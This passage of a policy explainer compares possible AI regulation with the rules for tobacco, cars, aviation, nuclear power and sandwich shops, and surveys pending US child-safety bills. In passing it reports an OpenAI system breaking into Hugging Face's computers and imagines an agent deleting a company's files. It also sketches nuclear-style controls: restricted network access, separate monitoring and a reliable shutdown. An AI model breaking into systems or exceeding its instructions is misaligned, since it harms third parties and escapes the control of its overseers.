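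Fraser and colleagues propose a general *duty of care*, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Such a duty would cover even dangers nobody has yet listed. ITIF objects that these duties are vague, invite lawsuits and push companies to block useful material on suicide or sexuality. Fraser and colleagues partly concede that a broad duty creates pressure for clearer rules. Britain, for example, set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules.

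### The bills in Congress

Two federal bills would apply different models nationwide. Like tobacco law, the GUARD Act (S. 3062), by Senator Josh Hawley and others, would set an age limit, barring under-18s from AI companions and requiring age checks. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, follows product liability law. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

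Other bills are closer to the media model. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a chatbot bill and public education on using chatbots responsibly. Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a rival package on 5 August, with "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The Senate wants technology companies to have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, which the House version does not impose. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By October lawmakers had still not agreed on the competing bills, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

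The annual defence bill is the most likely remaining way to pass such legislation this year. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Hawley and Durbin have put a different proposal into a Senate amendment to the bill. It would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. Durbin retires in January, and any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again.

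### When the injured person is not a user

All these approaches deal mainly with people who use the product. Warnings, ratings and age limits did not protect Hugging Face when an OpenAI system broke into its computers in July, because Hugging Face was not the customer. Nor would they protect a hospital from a cyberattack that a criminal planned with a chatbot, or a company from an AI agent that misread its instructions and deleted the company's files.

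Tobacco and cars injure bystanders. Governments responded to secondhand smoke by restricting where people could smoke, and a similar rule for AI would restrict which systems an agent can reach. For cars, the law relies heavily on a licensed and insured driver whom it can punish, but an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions has no such driver.

People who worry about such cases therefore usually compare AI with aviation or nuclear power. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulators certify each aircraft design before it carries passengers, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. In the American scheme, which NASA has run since 1976, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional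 violation generally avoids a penalty. Plaintiffs suing AI companies, by contrast, quote the companies' own disclosures against them.

Aviation also shows the danger of letting a company do too much of its own certification. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, whose manuals did not tell pilots about a new system that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI developers currently do nearly all the testing of their own systems.

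But the aviation method requires engineers to show that a failure able to destroy an airliner would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can calculate this because they know how each part fails. Nobody can make such a calculation for a language model, because its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

Nuclear regulation assumes that calculations may be wrong. Designers put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure releases radiation. Applying this approach to AI would mean assuming that a model will misbehave, and so limiting its network access, monitoring it with a separate system and keeping a reliable way to stop it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry also set up its own inspectorate, whose grades affect what each plant pays for insurance. This works because an accident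 at one plant could close them all, and AI companies may come to see accidents at their rivals as a similar threat.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. The US licensing agency approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and utilities went on burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does. Regulation was only one of several reasons for the lack of approvals. Reactors are also few and stay in one place, whereas anyone can copy a model's files once they are public. The comparison with reactors therefore suits the large data centres where companies train the most powerful models better than it suits the trained models.

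Existing laws borrow little from these industries. California's 2025 law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, as airlines report accidents. It does not require them to get approval before releasing a model.

### Is AI regulated less than a sandwich shop?

Campaigners often make this complaint by comparing AI with food. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a TED audience in 2025 that a sandwich was more regulated than AI. In December of that year Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. The comparison has many versions, and it is unclear who made it first.

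American rules on permission and inspection are stricter for sandwich shops than for chatbots. In most American cities, a sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens. Inspectors arrive unannounced, check that cold food is at or below 41°F (5°C), and can close the shop the same day. No American official has to approve a chatbot before its release, and none has a general right to walk in and test it.

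The claim that AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops is wrong if it means that fewer laws apply to them. They are subject to consumer protection, privacy and product liability law, to state chatbot laws, and in Europe to the AI Act and product safety rules. Ten states are suing OpenAI for penalties that a sandwich shop would not face. Food rules are also less consistent than the claim suggests. For years, the US Department of Agriculture made daily inspections of factories that produced open-faced meat sandwiches, while the FDA inspected makers of closed ones about once every five years.

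Food is also easier to inspect than chatbots. Contaminated food makes an estimated 48 million Americans ill each year and kills about 3,000, and scientists know the temperatures at which bacteria multiply. Even so, the benefits of particular rules can be hard to prove. An influential 2003 study credited letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

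An AI inspectorate would need staff who can test models, a legal right to test them and agreed limits on what a model may do. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff and has tested leading models before release, but it tests them by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a launch.
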